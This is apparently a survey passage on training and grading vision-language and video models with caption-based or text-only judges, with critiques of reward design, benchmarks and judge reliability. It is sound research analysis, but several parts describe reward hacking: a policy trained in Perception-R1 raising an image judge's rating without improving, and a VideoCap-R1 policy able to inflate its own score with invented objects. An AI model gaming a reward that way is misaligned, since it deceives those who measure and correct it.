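In *VisTW*, Tam, Pai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the image still matters when the judge has a reference answer. Their benchmark includes 131 questions about photos taken in Taiwan, for example of metro maps and restaurant menus. The researcher who took each photo wrote the question and the answer, and colleagues reviewed the answer. Six vision-language models then scored the answers of four models from 0 to 10. Each judge did this twice, once with the photo and once without it, and had the question and the reference answer both times. Three people also scored every answer, and their average was the human score.

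| Judge | Correlation with people, with the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.834 | 0.828 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.824 | 0.819 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.820 | 0.832 |
| GPT-4o | 0.799 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.750 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.735 | 0.736 |
| Average of all the judges' scores | 0.8463 | 0.8466 |

The table doesn't support Tam and colleagues' conclusion that the image generally helped. Three judges did better with the image and three without, and averaging the six judges' scores gave practically the same correlation either way.

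The models answering the questions needed the photos. When Tam and colleagues withheld them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score fell from 5.92 to 2.35 and GPT-4o mini's from 4.74 to 1.95. The image was still nearly redundant for judging, because the reference answer already contained what the judge needed from it. Every run included the reference, so the experiment doesn't show how well a caption would have worked in place of the reference.

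Correlation also doesn't reveal when a judge scores every answer one point too high, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Tam and colleagues found a similar offset when they tried to replace Gemini 2.0 Flash with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Qwen gave one model 4.12 where Gemini had given it 3.14, and gave its own answers 6.18 where Gemini had given them 4.87. Fitting a straight line to convert one judge's scores into the other's removed most of the difference. A builder who compares scores over time needs a conversion like this whenever the judge changes, since a new judge can otherwise make a model seem to have improved.

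*VisionThink* found no misjudgments in 1,000 checks, but its judge had an even easier task, marking each answer 0 or 1 against a reference answer. If the cases were a fair sample and the checkers were careful, zero errors in 1,000 cases implies a true error rate below about 0.3%. The paper doesn't explain how the checkers worked. The training data for the largest experiment also left out questions with no single right answer, such as requests for image descriptions or essays.

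Even so, a language model that compares meanings can clearly improve on a fixed rule. *VisionThink* gives an example from ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, where the question asks for a percentage and the correct answer is 47. The usual program accepts any number within 5% of the reference, so it marks 46 correct. It also converts "47%" to 0.47 and marks it wrong.

### What judges that see the image miss

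An image-reading judge is the natural benchmark for a text-only one, but it also makes mistakes. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges noticed errors planted in good answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions about images, then rewrote the answers to include specific errors, such as changing a red car to blue or adding a statue to a park that has none. People reviewed the results and kept only errors that ought to lower the score. Khan and colleagues did the same for images generated from text, which brought the total to over 4,000 cases and 40 kinds of error.

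The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, each at its highest reasoning setting. They scored one answer at a time, chose between the good answer and the altered one, or scored the altered answer with the good one as a reference. In some settings they missed more than half of the planted errors. That figure includes errors in generated images, where the judges did notably worse, so it may overstate the problem for answers about images. Still, the judges often overlooked invented details that contradicted the image, and more reasoning did not consistently help. Sometimes a judge mentioned the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score.

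Comparing two answers was the most reliable method, and scoring one answer at a time was the least reliable. The gap is partly due to how Khan and colleagues defined a miss. They counted a single score as a miss if it stayed the same after the error was added, but on a coarse scale a judge can notice a small error and still have no lower score that fits. However, Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that judges matched people better on pairs than on single scores, so the advantage of comparisons is probably real.

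The study has no text-only condition, so it can't show whether a judge with a good description would have caught more of the errors. Such a judge might catch more of the changed colours if the description states the colour, because it is easier to find a contradiction between two sentences than between a sentence and a picture. The invented statue is harder to catch, for the same reason as the invented teapot in earlier examples.

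These blind spots limit what a builder can learn by comparing a text-only judge with an image-reading one without human labels. When the judges disagree, at least one is wrong and people can find out which, but both may also prefer the same false answer, especially if the describer and the image-reading judge are the same model. Suppose the judges agree on 800 of 1,000 pairs. People label the 200 disagreements and a random 100 of the agreements, and they overturn eight of those 100 verdicts. About 64 of the 800 shared verdicts are then probably wrong, and comparing the judges with each other would not have revealed any of them.

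## Training against a reward model that is given ground-truth captions

A policy trained against a judge drifts towards the errors the judge misses. Sun and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023 with a reward model that could see the image. To address it, they gave the reward model human-written text about the image as well, a method they call factually augmented RLHF.

This reward model is therefore a hybrid, not a text-only judge. Its score, s(q, I, d, a), takes both the image I and the description d as input, so two images with the same captions can still get different scores. The captions are meant to help the reward model catch errors that it overlooks when it has only the image.

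### The procedure

Sun and colleagues started from LLaVA, whose training data GPT-4 had written without seeing the images. They used 98,000 of its conversations for supervised training and set 60,000 aside. To offset errors in GPT-4's answers, they added 122,000 examples based on human annotations: 83,000 yes/no questions, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 23,000 captions from Flickr30k, another photo collection.

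The 10,000 preference pairs came from the held-out conversations. The supervised model wrote new versions of the last reply in each conversation, and crowdworkers compared them. The reward model started as a copy of the supervised model, modified to output a single number, and was trained on these pairs with the pairwise loss.

Starting from the supervised model gives the reward model some ability to interpret images, but it also passes on the supervised model's mistakes. If the supervised model tends to see a rider on a parked motorcycle, the reward model probably will too. In early runs, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers, so Sun and colleagues made it larger, with 13 billion parameters even when the policy had 7 billion, and gave it a higher-resolution image encoder. They then added ground-truth captions to its input.

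For a question about a COCO photo, the reward model receives the photo, its five captions under the label "Factual Information", the question and the answer. For an A-OKVQA question, three rationales replace the captions. The reward model receives this text both when it trains on the 10,000 pairs and when it scores the policy's answers. Without the text in training, it would have had no examples of an answer losing because it contradicted a caption. The policy never receives the captions, so the finished model doesn't need them.

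Sun and colleagues then trained the policy on 50,000 LLaVA conversations, 12,000 A-OKVQA questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. They used only the first question of each conversation, because later questions follow GPT-4 replies that may contain hallucinations.

GPT-4 wrote the LLaVA questions from captions and object boxes, so many of them concern things the captions mention. The captions are probably less useful for questions from real users. The reward model received the captions but not the boxes, which are the better source for counts and positions.

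### The rest of the reward

The reward model's score r is one of three terms in the total reward:

R = r(I, d, q, a) + c + λ · n / 896

Here c is 2 if the answer matches a known correct answer, such as "yes" or option B, and 0 if it doesn't. Sun and colleagues call this a correctness penalty, but only the two-point difference between right and wrong answers matters. The number of tokens in the answer is n, and 896 is the maximum. The coefficient λ is −10 for general questions, −40 for requests for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for reasoning questions. An answer that is cut off also loses 8 points.

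A hundred extra tokens therefore lower the reward by 1.1 points on a general question and by 4.5 points in a detailed description. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a 4.5-point lead has a 99% chance of being preferred, so the penalty strongly favors short descriptions. On a reasoning question, a hundred extra tokens raise the reward by 0.3 points. The policy that later scored above GPT-4's own answers on LLaVA-Bench's reasoning questions was thus trained with a small length bonus on such questions.

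Sun and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the probability of an answer. The policy learns to maximise the average of

R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with β = 0.1

where the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, here the supervised model π₀, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL). Training took about 500 steps.

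### What the ablation shows

The table compares four versions of the 7B policy.

| Training | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF, 7B reward model | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF, 13B reward model | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Augmented RLHF, 13B reward model | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

MMBench has 2,974 multiple-choice questions, and POPE's questions are about whether a given object is in the picture. MMHal-Bench is a 96-question hallucination test in which GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6.

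With the 13B reward model, augmentation raised three of the scores and lowered POPE by 1.2 points. But the last row adds the correctness bonus as well as the captions, and apparently the length term too, since Sun and colleagues attribute plain RLHF's weak result on MMHal-Bench to its longer answers. Their appendix gives the coefficients but no run that has the captions without the other terms, so we don't know how much the captions contributed. The correctness bonus rewards right answers to multiple-choice questions, so it could explain the whole 2.5-point gain on MMBench. A length penalty could also reduce hallucinations without any captions, since shorter answers contain fewer claims.

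The augmented policy did slightly worse than the supervised model on MMBench and POPE, so on MMBench the augmentation mostly recovered what plain RLHF had lost. The drop on POPE probably means little, because accuracy hardly changed (82.9% against 83.1%). The policy did answer "yes" less often, to 42% of the questions compared with 47% before.

On MMHal-Bench the gain of 0.3 may be due to chance. With 96 questions and ratings this spread out, the margin of error on the difference between two models is roughly half a point, or somewhat less because both models answered the same questions. The share of answers that GPT-4 labelled as containing a hallucination also did not fall. It was 67% for the supervised 7B model and 68% after augmented RLHF, and it went from 55% to 57% for the 13B model. An answer with a hallucination gets between 0 and 2 points depending on how informative it is, and one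 without gets between 3 and 6. The average can therefore rise if answers become more informative, even when hallucinations stay just as common. These rates don't support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that their method effectively minimises hallucinations.

Sun and colleagues also used the augmented reward model to filter LLaVA's training data. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the data according to the reward model's scores and trained a new model on the rest. The new models scored between 81.2 and 81.8 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 81.0 for the original LLaVA, and results on the other benchmarks hardly changed. One of the two explanations they offer is that the reward model was still not good enough.

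### Grading the result with the same kind of judge

Both main benchmarks, LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-Bench, used the text-only GPT-4 as judge, so Sun and colleagues tested a method meant to reduce missed hallucinations with a judge that can also miss them.

MMHal-Bench also favours cautious answers, as Sun and colleagues warn. Its instructions tell GPT-4 to accept answers that express uncertainty or don't address the question directly, and an uninformative answer without a hallucination gets 3 points. The best model in the paper averaged 2.53, so a model that answered every question with "I can't tell from this picture" would have come first.

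One of Sun and colleagues' examples comes close to this. When asked for the gender of a motorcycle's rider in an image where nobody is riding it, the trained model answers that the image doesn't provide enough information and that the rider could be a man or a woman. This is better than the supervised model's answer that the rider is a man, but it still doesn't point out that there is no rider.

LLaVA-Bench has the opposite weakness, because its judge may favour long answers. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend using both benchmarks. A model that improves on both is less likely to have done so only by changing the length of its answers. Ratings from people who could see the images would have been better evidence, but the paper reports none for the trained models.

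### Written facts for a text-only judge

In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the terms of their reward separately on geometry problems, where the usual training rewards only the right final answer. In a check of 50 problems, this answer-only training raised a 7B model's correct answers from 30 to 38, but the number of figures it read correctly rose only from 22 to 24. The model had misread the figure in 15 of the 38 problems it answered correctly.

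To reward correct reading of the figure, Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve 2,101 problems and kept the 1,442 solutions with the right answer. A language model extracted the facts each solution had taken from the figure, such as GE = 10. People checked the facts for 100 problems and found minor errors in four. During training, a text-only judge, Qwen2.5-32B, decides whether each fact appears correctly in the policy's answer. The perception reward is the share of facts that the judge marks as correct.

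This reward made the policy repeat itself, so Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for repetition. The table gives the average accuracy on eight benchmarks, calculated from the scores they report.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right answer and format only | 50.6 |
| With the repetition penalty | 51.7 |
| With the perception reward | 51.6 |
| With both | 53.0 |
| With both, but an image-reading judge instead of the written facts | 51.0 |

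The repetition penalty, which uses no information about the image, helped as much on its own as the written facts did, and the two together helped more than either alone. The same could be true of Sun and colleagues' length term and captions, so a run with the captions alone would have been useful.

The image-reading judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, rated from 0 to 1 how well the policy's answer matched the picture. These ratings rose quickly and levelled off after about 100 steps, and from then on the policy got fewer final answers right than the one trained with written facts. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to raise its score without improving. A fixed list of facts leaves less room for this than a request for an overall rating. But the comparison changes both the judge's input and its task, so it doesn't show that text is a better input than an image.

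Written facts also don't make up for a weak judge. With a 7B judge in place of the 32B one, the trained policy did worse than the untrained model on two benchmarks, MathVerse (46.1% against 47.4%) and MathVision (24.2% against 25.1%). When Xiao and colleagues kept the 32B judge but reversed 20% of its verdicts at random, the policy still averaged 51.5%, above the 50.6% without the perception reward. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of answers, but a policy can learn to exploit a judge that makes the same error every time. A judge's rate of agreement with people counts both kinds of error alike, so it only partly predicts how well the judge will work in training.

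Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, retrained models with this method and compared them with models trained on the final answer alone. The method scored slightly lower on average across seven benchmarks, with 34.8% against 35.2% for a 3B model and 41.3% against 42.0% for a 7B model. This is only weak evidence against the method, because it had 1,442 training problems while the answer-only version had 2,101, and both made a single pass through them, whereas Xiao and colleagues had made 25.

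Cho and colleagues argue that the problem is which parts of the model the reward updates. When a model reads a figure correctly but reasons badly, a reward for the final answer penalises its image encoder along with the rest. They used a perception reward to update only the image encoder and the final-answer reward to update everything else. The perception reward comes from short questions about the figure, such as what length is marked on AB, which the model answers separately and a program checks against the correct answers. This raised the 3B model's average to 37.2%. When they replaced the perception reward with the share of written facts that a text-only judge found in the answer, the average was 36.2%, a point above training on the final answer alone.

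### Caption or image

*VCap*, which trains a vision-language model to write captions, is the most direct test of what a reference caption contributes. A frozen vision-language model compares the trained model's caption with a reference caption and checks each difference against the image. It then gives marks from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, with text quality counting for a tenth of the total. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model to be trained, wrote the reference captions for about 29,000 images before training.

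The developers repeated the training with a scorer that had only the image and with one that had only the reference caption. The table gives the results on two benchmarks for detailed captions.

| What the scorer receives | CapMAS | DecapBench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 69.2 |
| Image only | 77.7 | 69.5 |
| Reference caption only | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| Both | 81.5 | 73.3 |

Training against the scorer that had only the image produced almost no gain. With only the reference caption, the scorer was in effect a text-only judge, and training against it produced 3.1 of the 3.6 points gained on CapMAS and 2.5 of the 4.2 on DecapBench. This is good evidence that a text-only judge with a caption can train a model, at least to write captions. A plausible reason is that the reference gives the scorer specific points to check, as the list of facts did for Xiao and colleagues' judge.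 However, both benchmarks use models to grade the captions, and the image matters more on DecapBench.

The developers also calculate how many errors a reference can expose. Suppose an image contains N facts that someone could describe, the reference covers m of them, and the policy's caption gets e of them wrong. If the errors fall at random, the probability that the reference exposes none of them is

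P(none exposed) = (N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with e factors

With 100 facts, 20 of them in the reference, and three errors, the probability is 51%. If the reference covers 50 of the facts, the probability drops to 12%. The developers conclude that a poorer reference slows the training but doesn't change its goal of stating every fact and getting none wrong.

This holds only if the reference covers a random selection of facts. Captions and models tend to fail on the same things, such as small objects, so more errors will go undetected than the formula predicts. An invented object, like the teapot, is not one of the N facts, so no reference would expose it in this way.

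The developers then trained the original model again with references written by the first trained model, which raised CapMAS to 83.5. They also had people check the captions for 500 images. A judge model listed possible errors, and the annotators confirmed 494 of them in the new model's captions and 996 in GPT-5.4's, even though the new model's captions were four times as long, at about 1,500 words. The annotators only checked errors that the judge had listed, so the real numbers are probably higher. People agreed with the scorer on which of two captions was better in 61.1% of cases, counting ties as agreement. That is low for a scorer that worked this well in training, possibly because the captions came from five strong models and were hard to rank.

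### What the policy learns to do with its length

Policies trained on these rewards can learn to write much more or much less. Sun and colleagues' policy wrote longer answers under plain RLHF. The captions in *VCap* also became very long, probably because its scorer penalizes omissions. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), when the judge gave each caption a single overall score, the training reward rose quickly but the captions instead became much shorter and more cautious. They shrank most when the judge had no reference caption, and stayed longer when the reward came from comparing captions claim by claim.

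A policy can also learn to imitate the reference captions. In *BalCapRL* (2026), GPT-5-mini writes the references, and the policy earns separate rewards for covering what they mention, for making claims that the image supports, and for writing well. Without the reward for supported claims, the policy matched the references more freely, even where this made its captions less accurate. Sun and colleagues' reward model can check the image when an answer goes beyond the captions, but a text-only judge can't, so its builder needs another way to penalise false additions.

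## Training a video model on caption-based scores

*Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) used scores from a judge with no visual input to train a video model, LLaVA-Hound-DPO. GPT-4V wrote captions of the videos, and ChatGPT scored answers against those captions. Factually augmented RLHF had instead given its reward model both the image and human captions. A text-only judge is more attractive for video because a judge that reads images has many frames to process.

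### The procedure

1. Zhang and colleagues gathered 900,000 videos: 400,000 from WebVid, 450,000 from VIDAL and 50,000 from ActivityNet, which focuses on human activities.
2. They took ten evenly spaced frames from each video. GPT-4V received the frames and the video's original short caption, and wrote a detailed caption.
3. ChatGPT, which read only the detailed captions, wrote three questions with reference answers for each of 80,000 videos.
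4. Video-LLaVA, an open 7B model, trained on the captions and then on the 240,000 questions and answers, mixed with image data.
5. The trained model answered 20,000 of the questions six times each, with enough randomness that the answers differed.
6. ChatGPT scored all 120,000 answers. It received the question, the reference answer, the caption and the model's answer, wrote a short explanation, and gave a score from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness.
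7. For each question, Zhang and colleagues paired an answer that scored 3 or more with one that scored below 3. They dropped a question if all six answers fell on the same side. This left about 17,000 pairs.
8. The model trained on these pairs with DPO for three passes, about 420 steps.

Splitting the scores at 3 discards most of the information in the scale. A pair scored 5 and 1 counts the same as a pair scored 3 and 2, although ChatGPT may have judged the second pair to be only slightly different. According to the paper's text, the two answers were picked at random, one from each side of the split, but a diagram in the version that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 pairs the highest score with the lowest. Pairing the highest with the lowest would give more reliable labels.

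### What one label is worth

To check the scorer, Zhang and colleagues took 200 videos from each collection. Each video had one question and two answers, one ChatGPT had preferred and one it had not. GPT-4V scored the same answers from the frames, without the caption or the reference answer. The service that ran GPT-4V filtered out some requests, so only 490 videos had scores for both answers.

The correlation between ChatGPT's and GPT-4V's scores was 0.47, so ChatGPT's scores account for about 22% (0.47 squared) of the variation in GPT-4V's. Predicting GPT-4V's score for an answer from ChatGPT's would give errors only about 12% smaller than always guessing the average. The correlation is probably lower for ordinary answers, because the sample consisted of answers from opposite sides of the cut-off, which tends to raise a correlation.

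Zhang and colleagues also report that over 75% of ChatGPT's scores were within 1.31 points of GPT-4V's on a five-point scale. Both judges gave whole numbers, so these scores differed by at most one point and the rest by two or more.

ChatGPT's average score was 2.9 and GPT-4V's was 3.5. An answer that GPT-4V scores 3 may therefore get a 2 from ChatGPT, fall below the cut-off and become the rejected answer in a pair. ChatGPT may have been stricter because it had a reference answer to compare against.

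DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so agreement on preferences is the more relevant check. GPT-4V agreed with ChatGPT on 286 pairs, disagreed on 107 and gave both answers the same score on the other 97. Zhang and colleagues leave out the ties, which gives 73% agreement. With the ties included, GPT-4V confirmed 58% of the preferences. If the same shares held for the 17,000 training pairs, GPT-4V would confirm about 9,900 preferences, reverse 3,700 and see no difference in 3,400.

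A policy can still learn from labels this noisy if the errors are random, as Xiao and colleagues found when they reversed 20% of a judge's verdicts. Here many of the errors are probably not random, because they come from captions. GPT-4V wrote those captions and would probably repeat its mistakes when scoring, so the check is poor at finding them. Agreement with people could therefore be lower than 73%, or higher if GPT-4V made separate mistakes when scoring. Only human ratings of the answers would show which.

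In *CineMME* (2026), a benchmark of video understanding, two experts and Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only judge with textual references, scored 110 answers from 0 to 10. The judge's scores correlated at 0.758 with the experts' average, and the experts' scores correlated at 0.752 with each other. The two studies used different questions and scales, but 0.47 is well below what a text-only judge can reach with good references.

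### What the training gained

On three existing benchmarks of questions about short videos, MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA, the model's average accuracy rose from 62.65% to 70.75% after DPO. ChatGPT also grades the answers on these benchmarks, comparing each with a reference that is usually a single word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with three versions of ChatGPT as the grader, and on Zhang and colleagues' own tests.

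| Test | Video-LLaVA | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three existing benchmarks, March 2023 ChatGPT | 71.0 | 74.8 | 82.0 |
| The same, June 2023 ChatGPT | 59.7 | 62.7 | 70.8 |
| The same, November 2023 ChatGPT | 62.9 | 67.8 | 77.6 |
| NExT-QA, another existing benchmark | 49.0 | 60.6 | 74.3 |
| Own tests, videos from the three training collections | 39.4 | 66.1 | 75.5 |
| Own tests, videos from four other collections | 31.9 | 56.5 | 66.2 |

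DPO adds 7 to 10 points on the three existing benchmarks with every grader, so the gain doesn't depend on the grader's version. But the scores themselves do, and switching from the March version to the June version lowered the untrained model's score by 12 points, more than DPO added. Zhang and colleagues compare their model with some others by copying published scores, and they rightly warn that such comparisons are unsafe.

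A control run suggests that the scores helped. When Zhang and colleagues used the reference answer as the preferred answer in each pair and the model's own answer as the rejected one, accuracy on their tests fell by about 3 points instead of rising. But they report no run in which ChatGPT scored the answers without the caption. ChatGPT also always had a reference answer, and Tam and colleagues found that a judge with a reference answer hardly needed the image. The caption may therefore have contributed little to the scores beyond supplying the reference.

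In the paper's own tests, an answer counts as correct if ChatGPT gives it at least 3, the same cut-off that separated the training pairs. DPO raised accuracy on questions about MSVD videos from 67.0% to 73.6%, but the average score only from 3.09 to 3.12. Moving 6.6% of answers from 2 to 3 would alone have raised the average by about 0.07, so some other answers must have lost points. That is to be expected from training that treats a 3 and a 5 as equally good.

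### One set of captions at every stage

Zhang and colleagues built their tests with the same pipeline they used for training. For 2,000 videos from each of seven collections, GPT-4V wrote captions, ChatGPT wrote three questions and answers from each caption, and ChatGPT scored the model's answers using the caption as evidence. It was the same version of ChatGPT that had scored the training pairs. GPT-4V's captions were therefore the source of the pre-training data, the training questions and the test questions, and the evidence for both the reward and the test scores.

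Suppose a caption describes a truck as approaching when it is driving away. ChatGPT generates a question about the truck's direction, with "towards the camera" as the correct answer. The judge then gives the correct answer, "away", a low score, and DPO trains the model to avoid it. If GPT-4V makes the same kind of mistake on the test videos, learning this mistake raises the trained model's test score.

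The table roughly shows the size of this effect. Before DPO, the model was about 3 points ahead of Video-LLaVA on the three existing benchmarks with the June grader, but 27 points ahead on the tests built from its own training collections. The larger lead partly reflects a real skill, since the new tests ask for full sentences and the old ones for one word. But the model had also learned what GPT-4V tends to mention, which Video-LLaVA had not. Replacing ChatGPT's questions with another training set made almost no difference (66.2% against 66.1%), so Zhang and colleagues credited the lead to the large-scale training on captions.

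The gains on the existing benchmarks are better evidence, because those benchmarks' questions and answers don't come from GPT-4V's captions. Zhang and colleagues also used their own tests to choose their best model before running the existing benchmarks, so they did not tune it to the benchmark scores. In the published version, they recommend using their own tests only for development and treating the results as indicative.

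### The cost

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the scoring at under $20, at $1.50 per million tokens, and compare it with the $3,000 that Sun and colleagues paid for 10,000 human preferences. At that price, $20 buys about 13.3 million tokens, or 111 for each of the 120,000 answers. Captions are roughly 140 tokens long according to the published version, so they alone would cost about $25. The prompt's instructions add roughly 250 tokens, and the question, the two answers and the judge's explanation perhaps another 100. The total is then nearer $90, which is still only about half a cent per preference pair, compared with 30 cents for a human one.

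The estimate also leaves out the cost of the captions. At the $30 per million tokens that Zhang and colleagues quote for GPT-4V, writing 900,000 captions costs about $3,800, before any charge for the frames. Most of that money paid for training data. A team that wanted captions only for scoring would need them for at most 20,000 videos. Captioning those would cost about $1,300, including the frames, at the roughly 2,048 frame tokens that Zhang and colleagues give for a typical video. Having GPT-4V read the frames again for each of the 120,000 answers would cost about $7,400. Captions save money here because each one is used for six answers, and with a single answer per video they would save almost nothing.

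### What frames and captions lose in video

Turning a video into text loses information twice, first when someone selects the frames and again when the describer puts them into words.

Brief events can fall between sampled frames. Ten frames from a 30-second clip are about three seconds apart, so an event that lasts half a second, such as a glass being dropped, has about a 17% chance of appearing in one of them. With ten frames from a five-minute video, the chance is below 2%.

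**Repeated actions** are hard to count. If someone does a push-up every three seconds in the 30-second clip, each of the ten frames shows the same posture. The frames would look the same if the person did a push-up every 1.5 seconds or didn't move, so no describer could tell from them whether there were ten push-ups, 20 or none.

A caption can misstate or omit order and change even when the sampled frames show them. In one video that human annotators checked, a truck drives away from the camera, but GPT-4V wrote that it was approaching. In another, the scoreboard at a field hockey match changes from Monmouth 0, Rider 2 to Monmouth 1, Rider 2. The caption gives only the first score, so a judge reading it could mark down an answer that correctly mentions the goal.

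Frames contain no sound, so GPT-4V must have invented the engine sound that its caption of the truck video describes as "becoming increasingly prominent". A judge would take the caption as evidence that the video has such a sound.

These examples come from a check of 75 captions. Annotators found 21 wrong items in 14 of the videos and 12 missing items in eight. Zhang and colleagues report 81% and 89% accuracy, the shares of videos with no wrong item and with no missing item. Twelve omissions in 75 videos is surprisingly few for captions of 140 tokens, so the annotators probably counted only what seemed important to them.

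The comparison with GPT-4V can't detect what is lost by sampling frames, because GPT-4V was also given only frames. One result from Zhang and colleagues' own tests fits the idea that this loss matters. After DPO, the model scored 48.9% on videos from Something-Something V2 and between 68% and 74% on the other three outside collections. Something-Something V2 consists of short clips of people handling objects, and in many of its clips the main thing to recognize is the direction or order of the movement.

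### VLM-RLAIF: descriptions only for the labeller

*Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses descriptions earlier in the process and more sparingly. Its system, VLM-RLAIF, starts with a video model that has already had supervised training, and the same model writes the answers, the descriptions and the verdicts.

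The model writes two answers to a question about a video, then describes the video in segments of up to 20 frames each. Ahn and colleagues join the descriptions into one text, and the model uses this text and the video to choose the better answer. Ahn and colleagues trained a 13B reward model on 40,000 preferences collected this way. The reward model receives the video, the question and the answer, but not the description. They then trained a 7B policy against the reward model with PPO.

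VLM-RLAIF differs from Sun and colleagues' method, where the reward model receives the captions both in training and when it scores the policy. In VLM-RLAIF, the descriptions affect the policy only through the preference labels. The 100,000 examples in the PPO stage therefore don't need captions, but the reward model has no description of the video when it scores a new answer.

Ahn and colleagues trained versions with and without the descriptions. The table gives scores on a benchmark that rates answers about videos on five criteria.

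| Version | Average of the five criteria | Understanding of time |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 2.75 | 2.28 |
| RLAIF without descriptions | 3.21 | 2.78 |
| RLAIF, the video described in one piece | 3.37 | 2.97 |
| RLAIF, the video described in three segments | 3.49 | 3.23 |

The descriptions account for about 0.28 of the total gain of 0.74. Splitting the video into three segments helped the temporal criterion most, as expected, because the joined text then follows the order of events. A text-only pipeline could easily do the same. The gain from descriptions contrasts with the result of Chen and colleagues, whose GPT-4V judge agreed less with people when it worked through the image before judging. The video model of early 2024 was much weaker than GPT-4V, so a written description may have helped it more.

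The weakness is that the model grades itself from its own description of the video. In one of the paper's examples, two answers disagree about whether a weightlifter fails at the last attempt. The model describes him as succeeding every time and chooses the answer that agrees. If it had misread the video, its verdict would be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues raise this concern about VLM-RLAIF. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of what the model generates, and they don't report comparing its verdicts with people's. *ISR-DPO* describes how a video model that judges itself over several rounds can come to rely more on language than on the video, and how its answers can become longer and more hallucinated.

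### Video judges since 2025

Most recent judges for video answers take the frames as input. *VideoJudge* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges with 3B and 7B parameters on over 100,000 rated answers. A generator model wrote answers meant to deserve each rating from 1 to 4, and the team kept only those that a second model gave the intended rating. The 7B judge beat Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model about ten times its size, on three of four benchmarks.

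Waheed and colleagues also tested text-only Qwen3 judges with detailed descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. These judges did reasonably well on the two benchmarks made with the team's own pipeline but poorly on VATEX, which has human ratings. On LongVideoBench, they gave correct answers only slightly higher scores than wrong ones. Waheed and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the video. The comparison is not quite fair to the descriptions, because the text-only judges had at most 14 billion parameters and the video judges up to 72 billion. Several smaller video models also did badly on LongVideoBench. Still, the comparison is the most direct evidence on video, and it agrees with the results on images.

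Saving computation has also become a weaker reason to use captions. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a 4B reward model that reads a video once and scores all the candidate answers together. With four answers, this took up to four times less computation than scoring them separately, and it avoids most of the repeated reading that a caption would save. On the paper's new video benchmark, built from about 94,000 human judgments, the model picked the best of four answers 50.7% of the time, compared with 50.1% for GPT-5, 49.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but judging was clearly hard for these models even with access to the frames. The study did not test a judge that works from captions.

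Captions are still common in evaluation, usually alongside a reference answer. *MMOU* (2026), a benchmark of long videos with sound, has GPT-5 score open-ended answers using the question, the reference answer and a detailed caption that covers visuals, speech, sounds and music. The prompt tells GPT-5 to compare the answer mainly with the reference and to use the caption to find unsupported claims. Correctness counts for half the overall score, and completeness, faithfulness and clarity make up the rest. Including sound in the caption fills one of the gaps in LLaVA-Hound's captions, provided that the captioner can process audio.

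Text-only models also score captions while a video model is learning to write them. In *CapRL++*, published in 2026, Xing and colleagues extended their reward for useful image captions to video. Some of the multiple-choice questions ask when something happened, such as when a man first opens a blue door. A text-only model can't answer these from a caption that only lists events, so the reward encourages the video model to include times. A smaller reward checks that the times are in a valid format and in order, but not that they are correct. A third term, based on caption length, gives full marks up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072, to stop the model from writing longer captions to cover every possible question.

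In *AVC-DPO*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model without such a limit, using preference pairs chosen by a larger vision-language model. The average accuracy of its captions rose from 43.9% to 51.1% on a captioning benchmark. But the captions grew to an average of 680 tokens, and the model gained much less on the part of the benchmark that asks for a single sentence.

*VideoCap-R1* (2025) uses a riskier text-only score, because the policy itself writes the description that its caption is judged against. The policy first lists the people, objects and actions it has found in the video, then writes a caption. Qwen2.5-72B rates how completely the caption covers the list and how natural it sounds, each from 0 to 10, and the score is the sum divided by 20. If the policy lists a dog that isn't in the video and then mentions the dog in the caption, this score goes up. A second score offers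 some protection by comparing the events in the caption with those in a ground-truth caption.

Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, label the training data without a judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a detailed caption from the video and existing human captions, then repeatedly adds one visual error, keeping the earlier ones. Each caption therefore ranks below the one before it, provided that the first is accurate and each change really is an error. Models trained on the whole ranking scored slightly higher than models trained with DPO on the top two captions when the same Claude model graded them. In a comparison of 100 videos, people preferred the models trained on the whole ranking to models trained on the chain without its order only 53% of the time, which could easily be chance.

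## Finding the errors that pass unnoticed

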